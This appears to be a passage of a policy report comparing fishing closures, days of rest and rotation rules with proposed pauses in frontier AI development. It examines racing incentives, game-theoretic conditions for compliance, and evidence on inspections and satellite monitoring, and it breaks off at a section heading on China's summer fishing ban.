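# What makes mandatory periodic pauses in a competitive activity hold: fishing closures, days of rest, rotation rules and frontier AI

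## Mandatory periodic pauses and the cases examined

A mandatory periodic pause is a binding rule that requires competitors to repeatedly stop a stated activity for a limited time. Fishing boats stay in port during a closed season, shops shut on a weekly day of rest, and farmers on a shared canal close their gates until their next turn. Some of these rules have lasted for centuries, while others have failed quickly. Since 2023, researchers and companies have proposed similar pauses for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time and the work of building them.

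A breach is doing the paused activity while the pause is in force. Compliance is the share of participants, or of activity, that keeps to the rule. Erosion is the gradual wearing away of a pause through breaches, exemptions, repeal or workarounds (ways to satisfy the wording of the rule while defeating its purpose).

Competition makes such a rule hard to keep. A baker with no rival in town loses little by closing on Sunday, because customers buy their bread on Saturday or Monday instead. If a second bakery stays open, some of those customers go there, and a few never come back. Both bakers may prefer that everyone closes rather than everyone opens, but each may still open if he expects the other to. Fishing crews faced a similar problem before there were any closures. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, attributed most overexploitation of fisheries to the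 fish being common property. Another crew may catch the fish that one crew leaves in the water, so a crew that holds back alone mostly helps its rivals.

### Calendar, event and turn

Some pauses start on a date. A closed season and a sabbath both do, and everyone bound by them knows the date in advance.

Other pauses follow an event that recurs. Caddy, in *Indirect Approaches to Regulation of Fishing Effort*, a paper for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), describes fisheries in which managers end the season once the average weekly catch rate drops below a minimum agreed with the fishers beforehand. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) describes a similar scheme for AI, in which a developer pauses certain research each time one of its models fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers hear of it and pause related work, and all of them resume only on reaching certain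 safety thresholds. Anthropic has also imposed on itself a 14-day wait after each new frontier model, which Häggström (2026) attacks as far too short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. An event is less clear-cut than a date because someone has to decide whether it has happened, and that person may have reasons to say it hasn't.

A rotation rule gives each user of a shared resource a turn and bars them from using it at other times. Other users take their turns while one pauses, so the resource itself may never rest. A related practice rotates places instead of people. *What are temporary closures?*, a Pacific Community (SPC) guide for coastal villages, gives the example of a fishing ground divided into four parts. One part opens each year, so every part gets three years to recover.

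All of these differ from a moratorium, which is a single halt, with or without an end date, that is not designed to recur. After toxic waste from a steel plant killed fish along the coast of central Vietnam in April 2016, the government banned the sale of seafood caught within 20 nautical miles of the shore, and it lifted the ban on fishing in the upper waters at the end of September. *Rating the Effectiveness of Fishery Closures* (Elvidge, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) classes this as an ad hoc closure, but in this report's terms it was a moratorium. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends another moratorium, an immediate pause in AI research and development to allow time for an international deal. FAO (2023) uses the term differently, defining a fishing moratorium as any mandatory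 cessation for a specified period and including closed seasons.

Whether a pause recurs matters because repetition can both strengthen and weaken compliance. A crew that breaks this year's fishing closure will meet the same neighbours and inspectors next year, which gives it a reason to comply. But a recurring rule has to hold every time, and participants have years to learn its weak points.

### The fields

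A fishing closure bans fishing in a given area or for a given species, usually for part of the year. Closed seasons usually last a few weeks or months (FAO, 2024). In the waters off northern Palawan, which supply more than 90% of the Philippine catch of round scad, a cheap staple fish, boats may not use three kinds of net from 1 November to 31 January, when breeding peaks. The closure applies to commercial crews who would otherwise compete for the same shoals. Closures are most often meant to protect spawning or young fish, but Hall, in *The Use of Technical Measures in Responsible Fisheries*, adds that they can also hold back a fleet that has grown too large for its stock. In extreme cases, the closure lengthens until the open season lasts only a few days and the boats compete in what the trade calls a race for fish.

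Days of rest stop trade or labour at competing shops and other businesses for one day in seven. England had some Sunday restrictions by the 13th century, and American colonies copied and widened them. According to *Sunday Blue Laws*, an encyclopedia article from Middle Tennessee State University, these laws once barred most work on Sunday, while those that remain mostly concern the sale of alcohol. Legislators first wanted to protect worship, but the US Supreme Court upheld Maryland's law in *McGowan v. Maryland* (1961) on the ground that the state may provide a common day for leisure and family.

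Rotation rules govern the use of canals, pastures and some inshore fishing grounds. An irrigator may draw water for a set number of hours and then wait days for the next turn, and herders may have to keep their animals off a pasture until their own period begins. The competitors are neighbours who often know each other well. The rules are meant to divide a scarce resource without conflict, and sometimes also to rest the grass or the fish stock.

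Developers train a frontier AI model by passing huge quantities of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers and altering the numbers step by step until the network performs better. This takes compute, the computing power used to train, test and run AI models. Compute comes from large numbers of specialised chips in data centres. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe practice at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in its essay *When AI builds itself*. They divide the rest of the work into engineering (writing the code and overseeing the training) and research (choosing experiments, reading the results and deciding what to try next).

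AI models now do much of both. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Anthropic also has each new model speed up code that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. People still chose most of the goals. If AI models took over that part too, the result would be full recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models, which then build better ones still. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that this was starting to happen across the industry.

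Some proposals for AI would halt all research and development, while others would impose only a waiting period, a fixed time after a new model is trained during which it may not help build its successors. The competitors include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and developers in China. The pause is meant to give safety research and public institutions time to catch up. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He thinks extra time would be far more useful now.

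### How AI developers compete

Developers sell access to their models, and customers can switch to a better one. A lead may also be self-reinforcing, to the extent that the best model speeds up work on the next. The resulting fear, in the words of Anthropic's essay, is that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". Favaro and Clark argue that one lab could pause alone immediately, but that this would accomplish much less, since it would mainly change which company is in front.

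This reasoning led Anthropic, in February 2026, to drop its pledge to stop training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to make them safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. An executive told *Time*, in a remark relayed in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it guards against had not yet arisen. A company that profits from racing also has a motive to describe the race as forced on it, so these statements alone are weak evidence. However, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) claims that recruits, and sometimes customers, reward careful developers and that rivals then copy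 the careful practice, although Amodei accepts that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real".

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, make the logic exact. Two firms each choose a speed between zero (pausing) and one (racing), and a firm's capability *A* is the sum of its past speeds. Firm *i*, facing rival *j*, earns profit at the rate exp(α*A*ᵢ − β*A*ⱼ), with α greater than β and both above zero. Its own progress raises its profit and the rival's progress lowers it. Take invented values of α = 0.3 and β = 0.2 per year, and two equal firms that each earn 1 at the start. A year later the firm earns:

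| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm pauses | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Firm races | 1.35 | 1.11 |

A firm that pauses alone is set back by 18%, while a joint pause leaves it where it was. Each firm earns more by racing, whatever its rival does. Both also earn more when both race than when both pause, so on profit alone neither has a reason to want a pause.

Firms in the model have a reason to pause because racing risks disaster. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*, more slowly than a racing firm's capability. Whenever the leading firm's capability is above that threshold, a disaster can strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. If one of two equal firms pauses alone, it gains no protection, because the risk then depends on its rival's capability. The effective hazard is the constant yearly rate of disaster equivalent to the risk from racing. If it is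 at least (1 − *g*)(α − β), two equal firms starting at the threshold do at least as well by advancing together at speed *g* as by racing. With the values above and *g* = 0.5, this minimum is 0.05, or roughly a 5% chance of disaster a year.

Two firms can both want joint restraint without it being stable. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium at low hazard and restraint is the only one at high hazard, where an equilibrium is a state from which neither firm gains by departing alone. In between, both are equilibria, and each firm's best course depends on what it expects the other to do. A binding rule can probably do most in this middle range, because it can change expectations without having to change either firm's profits. The basic model makes cooperation easier in one respect, by assuming that each firm sees the other's progress at once.

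A competitor's position in the race also matters. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which treats the competitors as states, contrasts a front-runner that can pause from a position of strength with a laggard tempted to cut corners to catch up. In the restrained equilibrium of Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader likewise stops and waits while the follower keeps racing. A rule that stops everyone at once therefore requires more restraint from the follower than even this cooperative outcome does.

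Evidence on how people behave in such races is thin. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants who played in pairs. In each round, a player took either a safe step of length 1 or an unsafe step of length 1.5, which paid more immediately but raised that player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, players facing 90% chose unsafe steps about as often as those facing 60%. Players were more likely to take an unsafe step if their opponent had taken one in the previous round. The effect of falling behind, which the paper's title asserts, is less certain, as it was statistically significant in one of the two fullest analyses (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). Both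 findings came from exploratory analysis after the planned tests had failed. The risk in the game also fell on the player who took it, whereas the disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's model hits everyone.

### Four senses in which a pause can hold

People who call a pause a success may mean any of three things. The first is that participants stop this time. Elvidge and colleagues estimate this from satellite images of the lamps that some boats use to attract fish. In the simplest version of their index, a closure scores 90% if the number of detected boats falls to 20, from 200 in the same months of earlier years. The second is that participants stop year after year, which one good season cannot show. The third is that the rule stays in law. The Philippines has had a permanent, rather than periodic, ban on commercial boats in its coastal waters since 1998, yet commercial fishing remained common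 in many of those waters.

In the remaining sense, a pause holds if it serves its purpose. SPC's guide treats more fishers respecting the ban as a sign of obedience, and large numbers of young fish as a sign that the ban is serving its purpose. The distinction matters because closed seasons, according to Caddy, are in most cases easier to enforce than catch quotas but have still largely failed to control how heavily a stock is fished. This is an expert's summary of experience, given without figures, but simple arithmetic shows how it can happen.

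A hypothetical bay has 40 boats that each land 10 tonnes a month, or 4,800 tonnes a year in total. To reduce that total, the authorities close the bay every April. All 40 crews obey every year, and nobody tries to repeal the rule. But the owners fit larger nets, and each boat now lands 11 tonnes in each of the 11 open months, which brings the total to 4,840 tonnes. The closure passes the tests of compliance and survival in law, but it does not reduce the catch. (If all the extra fishing had come in the first weeks of May, it would have been a reopening surge, a burst of activity when a pause ends.) In a second bay with the same fleet and rule, five crews poach throughout April at their usual rate, and no one buys larger nets. That bay lands 4,450 tonnes, so the closure reduces the catch despite worse compliance.

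### Why compare these cases with AI

No binding, recurring pause in frontier AI has a record long enough to study, so evidence about what makes one hold has to come from other fields. In all the older cases, rivals gain by carrying on, each one's willingness to stop depends on whether the others stop, and the rule has to work more than once. The cases differ in monitoring, meaning any way of finding out whether participants have stopped, and in legitimacy, meaning the belief of those bound by a rule that it is right and that its makers were entitled to make it. These differences help to separate the causes.

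The older cases still differ greatly from frontier AI. A crew that stays ashore for a month loses about a month's catch, while an AI developer whose models speed up its own research may lose more than a month of progress. Fish breed without help during a closure, but safety research advances only if people do it. Favaro and Clark warn that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, let alone a fishing fleet with its lamps lit. But there are only a handful of leading AI developers, and they may find it easier to agree than thousands of boat owners. Any of these differences could make the comparison fail on a particular point, so each lesson from the older cases has to be tested separately against the facts of AI development before it is applied to AI.

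## What a participant gains by breaking a pause

A skipper who thinks only of money will stay out of a closed area when the penalty for fishing there, multiplied by the chance that he will have to pay it, exceeds the extra profit. If the trip would earn him an extra $1,000 and the authorities punish one breach in twenty, the penalty has to exceed $20,000 to deter him.

This calculation treats the night as a single event and ignores the other skippers. If the pause recurs, they may stop complying next season if they learn that he broke this one.

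### When the same rivals meet again

Suppose each participant earns *c* per period while all of them keep the pause. A participant who breaks it earns a larger amount, *d*, in each of the *k* periods it takes the others to find out. The others then abandon the pause too, and everyone earns *n* per period, which is less than *c*. A payoff one period away is worth δ times as much as the same payoff now, where δ is between 0 and 1.

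Permanent compliance is worth *c*/(1 − δ) in total. A breach is worth *d* for *k* periods and *n* after that, or [*d*(1 − δᵏ) + *n*δᵏ]/(1 − δ). Compliance pays at least as well when *c* ≥ *d*(1 − δᵏ) + *n*δᵏ, which rearranges to:

δᵏ ≥ (*d* − *c*)/(*d* − *n*)

With *c* = 10, *d* = 14 and *n* = 4, the right-hand side is 4/10, or 0.4. If the others find out after one period, δ must be at least 0.4. If they find out after four, δ must be at least the fourth root of 0.4, about 0.8. For a participant with a δ of 0.5, compliance is worth 20. A breach is worth 18 if the others discover it after one period and 23 if they discover it after two, so this participant gains by cheating only in the second case.

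*The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a 2003 report to the European Commission by Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, uses the same reasoning to explain how rival firms can keep prices high without a formal agreement. For a firm that can borrow freely at interest rate *R*, the report sets δ at 1/(1 + *R*). At 10% a year, δ is 0.91, so such a firm would comply in the example even if a breach took four years to come to light. A crew that will lose its boat unless it makes next month's loan payment is far less patient.

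The threat also has to be believable. Ivaldi and colleagues require that retaliation hurt the offender enough, and that the others still want to carry it out when the time comes. The second condition is hard to meet in a fishing closure, because if forty crews return to the spawning grounds after one of them poached, they mostly hurt themselves. Retaliation aimed at the offender alone, such as a fine, avoids this problem.

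### What shifts the result

More participants make compliance harder to sustain. In Ivaldi and colleagues' basic model, a firm that undercuts the agreed price takes the whole market for one period, and the minimum δ is 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of firms. The minimum rises from 0.50 for two firms to 0.67 for three and 0.90 for ten, because each firm's share of the joint profit shrinks while the gain from cheating stays the same. The number of participants probably has a weaker effect on a fishing closure, because a single poaching crew cannot take the entire catch.

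Long gaps between encounters raise the minimum, as slow detection does. Ivaldi and colleagues mention that the US government bought vaccines in bulk to break up collusion among suppliers. Larger and rarer contracts gave each supplier more to gain by undercutting the others and made retaliation slower. By the same logic, one three-month pause a year may be harder to sustain than a week's pause every month, although the total time is about the same.

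Participants may also be unable to tell a breach from bad luck. Crews who find few fish at the end of a closure do not know whether a neighbour poached or the fish bred badly. Firms that cannot see one another's prices have a similar problem when sales collapse. In Ivaldi and colleagues' model, firms must respond to every collapse with a price war, even when nobody has cheated, because otherwise a firm could cheat and blame bad luck. If bad luck occurs in at least half of all periods, no price war is long enough to deter cheating.

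The gain from a breach may also peak at certain times. In the worked example, if the gain doubles from 4 to 8 for one season and detection takes one period, the minimum δ for that season rises from 0.40 to 0.57. Predictable peaks make a pause harder to sustain than random ones because retaliation arrives in the slack period, when there is less to lose. When demand swings 50% above and below its average, Ivaldi and colleagues' formulas for two firms give a minimum δ of 0.60 if the swings are random and 0.63 if they alternate. Many fish gather in dense shoals to spawn, so a closure timed to protect breeding may forbid fishing when it would be most profitable.

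Participants who doubt that the rule will last act as if they were more impatient. If there is a 20% chance in each period that the pause lapses for some other reason, such as repeal, they in effect multiply δ by 0.8. The table gives the minimum δ for the worked example.

| Periods before discovery | Pause certain to continue | 20% chance of lapsing each period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
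| 2 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 12 | 0.93 | impossible |

A known final date makes a pause even harder to sustain. In the last period, nobody has future cooperation to lose, so calculating participants will breach. Since they expect that, they have no reason to comply in the period before it either, and so on back to the first period.

### When one breach can win the whole contest

The analysis so far assumes that the offender ends up worse off once the others respond, but a breach might win it a lead that rivals can never close. If the offender's later payoff is 12 instead of 4, the right-hand side of the condition becomes (14 − 10)/(14 − 12), or 2. Since δᵏ cannot exceed 1, the participant does better by breaking the pause, however patient it is and however fast the others find out.

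A small chance of such a victory can be enough to justify breaking the pause. In the original example, with a δ of 0.9 and discovery after one period, compliance is worth 100 and a breach only 50. Suppose a breach also brings some chance of a prize worth 1,000 today, in place of the low payoffs after collapse. Breaking the pause then becomes the better bet once that chance passes about 5%.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a one-round race to build the first powerful AI, with a single winner. Each of *N* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success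 at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. Keeping a pause would be a precaution in this model, since it slows the team and lowers the risk.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than a rival's victory. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have probability 1/*N*. The expected gain and loss balance at a safety level of *s* = μ/(*eN*), or at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, the probability of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity *e* reduces these figures to zero and 60%. Extra teams add danger because each team is less likely to win and bear the consequences of its own shortcuts, while a shortcut still raises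 its chance of winning by the same amount.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the probability of disaster rises further, to 67% for two teams and 83% for five with the first set of values. A leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut its own safety to stay ahead. This is a weak argument against monitoring a pause, because the teams learn how capable their rivals are, whereas monitoring shows whether rivals are keeping to a rule. The race also has only one round, so no team could respond to a breach.

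Monitoring matters more in models where firms can respond to each other. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms each decide when to stop for good, and each learns that the other has stopped only after a delay. If the delay is very long, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops. If it is short enough, both eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped. A pause that starts on a fixed date for everyone might ease this problem, since no one would have to stop first.

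In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms and a rising safety threshold, and also consider progress that stays hidden until a firm deploys it. If safety advances at half of full speed, a firm that races in secret for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed progress, and keeps that lead after its rival finds out. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint survives only if the delay before discovery is short enough. At high risk, restraint can survive any delay, because even a firm with a secret head start would lose more from the danger than it gained from the lead.

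Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much the prize matters. In this model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months. Labs race partly to win and partly because each bears only some of the danger it creates. Removing the prize first eliminates over 90% of the difference in the probability of catastrophe between racing and the common rule, or 69% under a less pessimistic assumption about the danger. Averaged over both orders of removal, the prize accounts for 65% and 44% of the difference, respectively. But Gan chose the labs' sensitivity to the prize to make them race at an assumed speed, so the prize's large role partly follows from that assumption.

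### What breaches have paid in practice

New England's groundfish fishery, which catches haddock and other species that live near the seabed, provides some of the best figures on an individual's decision to break a pause. King and Sutinen (2010), in *Rational noncompliance and the liquidation of Northeast groundfish resources*, surveyed fishers, managers, scientists and enforcement officials in 2007 and estimated that 12–24% of the catch was illegal, up from 6–14% in the 1980s. These figures cover violations of rules on net sizes, days at sea and landings as well as closed areas.

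*Improving U.S. Fisheries Enforcement*, an account of the same research, reports that only 11% of violations led to a penalty and that a typical mid-size trawler could earn up to $5,500 more per trip by fishing illegally. The Lenfest Ocean Program's *New England Fisheries Enforcement* (2009), a summary by the study's funder, puts the average increase in profit at $4,334. Both state that the gains were five times the expected penalty. The lower figure is probably the profit left after expected penalties, since subtracting a fifth of $5,500 leaves $4,400.

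These numbers imply a typical penalty of about $10,000, if each illegal trip counts as one violation. To make breaches unprofitable, the authorities would have had to raise the penalty to about $50,000 or punish more than half of all violations.

In Tel Aviv the problem was more the size of the penalty. A 1980 by-law required most shops to close on the Sabbath, but supermarket chains opened anyway. The city fined their branches 660 shekels each Sabbath, later 730, the most the law allowed for that kind of fine. Small grocers who had stayed shut and lost customers sued the city, and the Supreme Court of Israel decided their appeal in *Bremer v. Tel Aviv-Jaffa Municipality* in June 2013. The court concluded that opening was worthwhile for the chains despite the fine. Every shop faced the same fine, so an amount that could deter a corner grocer could still be a minor expense for a supermarket.

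The city also kept the fines, collecting about 10.8 million shekels between 2008 and June 2013, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Tel Aviv court rules against closing Shabbat violators for now*. That works out at 50 to 60 fines per Saturday, whereas 245 such businesses opened on Saturdays in 2013. Even allowing for unpaid fines and for fewer open shops in earlier years, many breaches may not have been fined.

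One of the judges called the fines a "Sabbath Tax". The Supreme Court of Israel did not order the shops to close, but it gave the city 60 days to reconsider its enforcement, including whether to use its power to ask a municipal court for orders forbidding them to open. Such orders would have removed the option of paying to stay open. The city then took 21 repeatedly fined shops to court, but the judge declined to close them. Meanwhile, the council passed a new by-law that would license 164 markets to open on the Sabbath. Globes' *Tel Aviv supermarkets can open Saturdays* reports that the same judge later ruled the amended by-law valid, which made the openings legal.

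### Compliance when a breach would pay

It is harder to explain why so many people comply. In New England, breaking the rules earned five times its expected cost, yet at least three-quarters of the catch was legal. Fishers in the survey thought that 16% of their colleagues routinely broke the law. Enforcement staff gave the highest estimate, 35%.

Mistaken beliefs account for part of this. Fishers guessed that the authorities detected 42% of violations of US fishery law, while enforcement staff guessed 24%. If fishers had also believed that every detected violation led to a penalty, they would have expected to pay nearly four times as much as they really did. Even then, a breach would have brought in about 30% more than they expected it to cost.

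Fear of a general collapse is not a convincing explanation either, because one boat among many can expect its breach to have little effect on what the others do. The Lenfest Ocean Program cites other studies in which most fishers complied most or all of the time because of moral obligation and social pressure. The calculation includes neither.

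## Detecting breaches: inspectors, satellites and predictable checks

The expected penalty for a breach depends on how likely the authorities are to notice it, and participants can lower that likelihood by learning when inspectors come and what they overlook. This learning is hard to study because people who break a rule usually hide it. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) got around this in Chile by sending disguised shoppers to ask for illegal fish.

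### Inspections in Chile's street markets

Chile bans the fishing and sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduce. Low- and middle-income Chileans eat more hake than any other fish, and about 90% of fish stalls sell it in an ordinary month. The fishers work at night in small boats from hundreds of scattered villages, so the national fisheries service, Sernapesca, decided to police the street markets instead. Sellers move between markets in groups called circuits. A circuit might set up in one neighbourhood on Sundays and Wednesdays and in another on Tuesdays and Fridays.

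The trial took place in September 2015 and covered 106 circuits in the five central regions where boats land 98% of Chile's hake. The researchers randomly assigned 83 circuits to receive inspections and 23 to receive none. Inspectors who found hake confiscated it and fined the seller $200, about two weeks' earnings. Inspectors were to follow a fixed weekly timetable in 39 circuits and vary their days in the other 44. The researchers also assigned 49 of the inspected circuits to one visit a week and 34 to two. In some areas, both with and without inspections, Sernapesca used letters, leaflets and posters to ask shoppers not to buy hake that month.

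To measure sales, 29 people posing as ordinary customers made about 900 visits to stalls. They asked for hake even when none was visible. The shoppers did not know which circuits were due for inspections, and the inspectors did not know about the study.

### How a seller weighs the risk

A seller in Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model starts with the same calculation as the skipper outside a closed area. Selling illegal hake openly pays if the day's profit, *v*, is greater than *pF*, where *F* is the fine and *p* is her estimate of the chance that an inspector visits that day. But she can also spend *c* to hide the fish, which lets her avoid the fine in a share *g* of visits. Selling in secret pays if *v* − *c* is greater than *pF*(1 − *g*).

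Suppose that illegal hake brings in $10 a day and costs $1 a day to hide, and that the fine is $200. Selling it openly is profitable only if the seller expects inspectors on fewer than 5% of days. If she has learnt to escape 70% of fines by hiding the fish, selling it secretly is profitable as long as she expects inspectors on fewer than 15% of days.

Each visit affects both *p* and *g*. The seller estimates *p* largely from how often inspectors have come so far, so a visit makes her expect more of them, which discourages her from selling. But it also shows her how they search. She may notice, for example, that they rarely open the coolers at the back of a stall, and knowing how to escape a fine encourages her to sell.

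More frequent visits speed up both kinds of learning. In the researchers' simulation of 30 periods, inspectors had either a 50% or a 30% chance of visiting in each period. Frequent visits reduced sales faster at first, but sellers also began hiding fish sooner. Between about the 12th and 24th periods, sellers sold more under frequent visits than under infrequent ones.

In the model, this result reverses in the long run. Sellers eventually know the true rate of visits and have no more tricks to learn. No trick works every time, so more visits then mean more fines. In the dollar example, sellers who can escape at most 70% of fines carry on if inspectors come on 10% of days but stop if they come on 20%.

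### What the shoppers found

Inspections clearly reduced open sales. The share of stalls displaying fresh hake fell by 18 percentage points more in circuits with inspections alone than in circuits with neither inspections nor the campaign. But including hidden and supposedly frozen hake reduced the extra fall to 13 points, which was no longer statistically significant.

Some sellers hid their hake and sold it to customers who asked. Others put it on ice and claimed it dated from August, before the ban. Frozen hake was illegal too, but inspectors were much less likely to fine anyone for it. Many sellers admitted to the shoppers that the "frozen" fish was fresh. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits used one of these tricks. Shoppers found neither trick in uninspected markets more than 10 kilometres from an inspected one.

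The inspectors recorded illegal hake at 11% of the stalls they checked, about a third of the rate the shoppers found. Sernapesca would have greatly overestimated compliance if it had relied on its own inspections.

The table shows how much more the share of stalls selling hake in any form fell under each treatment than in circuits with neither inspections nor the campaign. As a rough guide, an effect at least twice its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance.

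| Treatment | Extra fall (percentage points) | Standard error | Cost per hake saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable visits | 19.2 | 9.4 | $4.51 |
| Predictable visits | 6.0 | 8.3 | $13.11 |
| One visit a week | 16.2 | 9.0 | $4.13 |
| Two visits a week | 7.0 | 9.5 | $17.79 |
| Consumer campaign alone | 13.1 | 7.4 | $4.98 |

The trial is fairly good evidence that unpredictable visits work better than predictable ones (p = 0.036). They cost Sernapesca about 10% more because inspectors had to be on call for longer, but the cost per hake saved was only about a third as much. Unpredictable visits probably worked better because sellers who knew the timetable sold their hake elsewhere. In the second half of the month, the same sellers were more likely to offer hake on weekdays when they had never met an inspector. This evidence is weaker because Sernapesca's staff chose which market in a circuit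 to visit instead of picking one at random.

The evidence on how often to inspect is much less clear. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak say in their summary that frequent inspections were less effective, but a difference this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.28). A more cautious reading is that extra visits brought no visible benefit. Circuits assigned to frequent visits received about four on average during the month, while the others received between one and two. About three in ten of the circuits due for inspections received none.

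The week-by-week pattern does fit the learning model. Sales were similar under both inspection frequencies at the start of the month, but by the end they were higher where inspectors came more often. But the researchers did not specify their tests of learning in advance, which makes it easier to find a pattern that fits.

A further weakness of all these estimates is that, before the visits began, stalls in circuits assigned to inspections alone were already about 9 percentage points more likely to sell hake than those in the comparison group. If that gap arose by chance, part of the later fall may have been a return to normal. Hake also became much scarcer in the comparison group during the month, so most of the overall decline had some other cause.

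The consumer campaign reduced total sales about as much as inspections did, and shoppers found no hidden or "frozen" hake in the circuits that had only the campaign. The campaign lowered *v*, the profit from selling, and carried no fine, so sellers had nothing to gain from hiding fish. The Chilean government expanded the campaign in 2016 and ran similar ones for three other species.

The drop in market sales also seems to have affected fishers. In villages that supplied at least one inspected circuit, fishers were 24 percentage points more likely to report earning less in September 2015 than a year earlier. They were recalling their income from all fish months later, so this is only indirect evidence that they caught less hake.

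The trial covered a single September, so it did not test whether sellers facing an annual ban use what they learn in one season to evade inspectors in the next. If they do, inspectors would have to change their methods to catch them, and a new pause could look more effective in its first year than it will be later.

Unpredictable visits also need enough inspectors. In the dollar example, skilled sellers stop only where inspectors come on more than 15% of days. Suppose a circuit uses two markets and the authorities have enough inspectors to visit one on 20% of days, or each on 10%. Splitting the visits stops nobody, while concentrating them stops sales in one market. With twice as many inspectors, an equal split stops sales in both. An inspectorate with very few staff, for fish markets or for AI data centres, may therefore do better in the long run by concentrating on one place, even though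 everyone will soon know which one.

### Counting lit boats from space

Irrigators on a shared canal can watch one another work, but few people see what happens on the open sea at night. Elvidge and colleagues built an index from satellite images of fishing lamps, which provides some of the missing information.

Nightly counts of lit boats are unreliable. In Indonesian waters, the counts drop by about 95% at full moon, partly because the lamps stand out less and attract fewer fish. Clouds also hide boats, and crews go out less in the stormy season. The researchers therefore compare whole months instead of single nights.

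The index is 100 × (*R* − *B*)/*M*, where *B* is the number of boats detected in a month of the closure, *R* is the average for the same month before the closure existed and *M* is the larger of the two. A score of −50% means twice as many boats were detected as before.

In the first three years of the closed season off northern Palawan, the number of lit boats fell by an average of 58% during the closed months, compared with about 3% in the same months of earlier years. The rule covers only three kinds of net, so some of the remaining boats may have been fishing legally.

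Maps of the index also show where compliance was worst. In one zone north of Busuanga Island, the satellite detected more boats during the closures of 2015 and 2016 than in the same months before the rule existed. The Philippine fisheries bureau increased enforcement there in 2017, and the zone's score rose. Compliance was improving across the whole closed area by then, so the extra enforcement may not fully explain the rise.

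The bureau also receives email or text alerts giving the positions of boats detected overnight in closed waters, usually between 5 and 6 in the morning. It uses them to plan the day's patrols and reports that the alerts lead to dozens of apprehensions a year. Patrols can therefore be based on where boats were detected instead of a timetable, which should make them harder to predict.

The Daily Tribune (2026) reports that the Palawan closure also still runs every year, and that the average length of round scad rose from 16.8 centimetres in 2015 to 17.6 in 2024. The bureau takes this as a sign of a healthier stock, but a change of 5% over nine years could have other causes.

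Elvidge and colleagues also examined Cauayan, a municipality under the Philippines' permanent ban on commercial boats in coastal waters. Crews had long ignored the ban when provincial officials and other organisations began a campaign to enforce it at the end of March 2014. The index averaged 1% before the campaign and 74% over the nearly four years that followed.

Compliance in Cauayan dipped for two or three months around August each year. The boats detected in recent Augusts were mostly in a narrow strip just inside the outer boundary. The researchers suggest that fishing may have been so good in those months that captains accepted the risk. That would fit the theory that a rule is harder to sustain when the gain from breaking it peaks predictably. If so, an annual average can hide regular breaches in the months when crews gain most from them.

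Boats also left much of the neighbouring waters of Ilog, although officials there made no special effort to enforce the ban. The two municipalities share a fishing ground, and Elvidge and colleagues think the same few companies worked in both and decided to obey the rule in both. Chilean sellers instead moved their illegal sales to days and markets without inspections. The boats may have responded differently because they could fish legally nearby. The satellite detected more of them just outside the closed waters than before, so some crews had probably moved there and kept fishing.

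The index misses most trawlers and boats with gill nets (walls of mesh that trap fish by the gills), because they carry few lamps for the satellite to detect. Fuel costs, fish prices and climate cycles such as El Niño can also change the number of boats in a month for reasons unrelated to the rule. The satellite record begins in April 2012, so the index cannot rate a closed season that was already running every year by then.

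### China's summer ban

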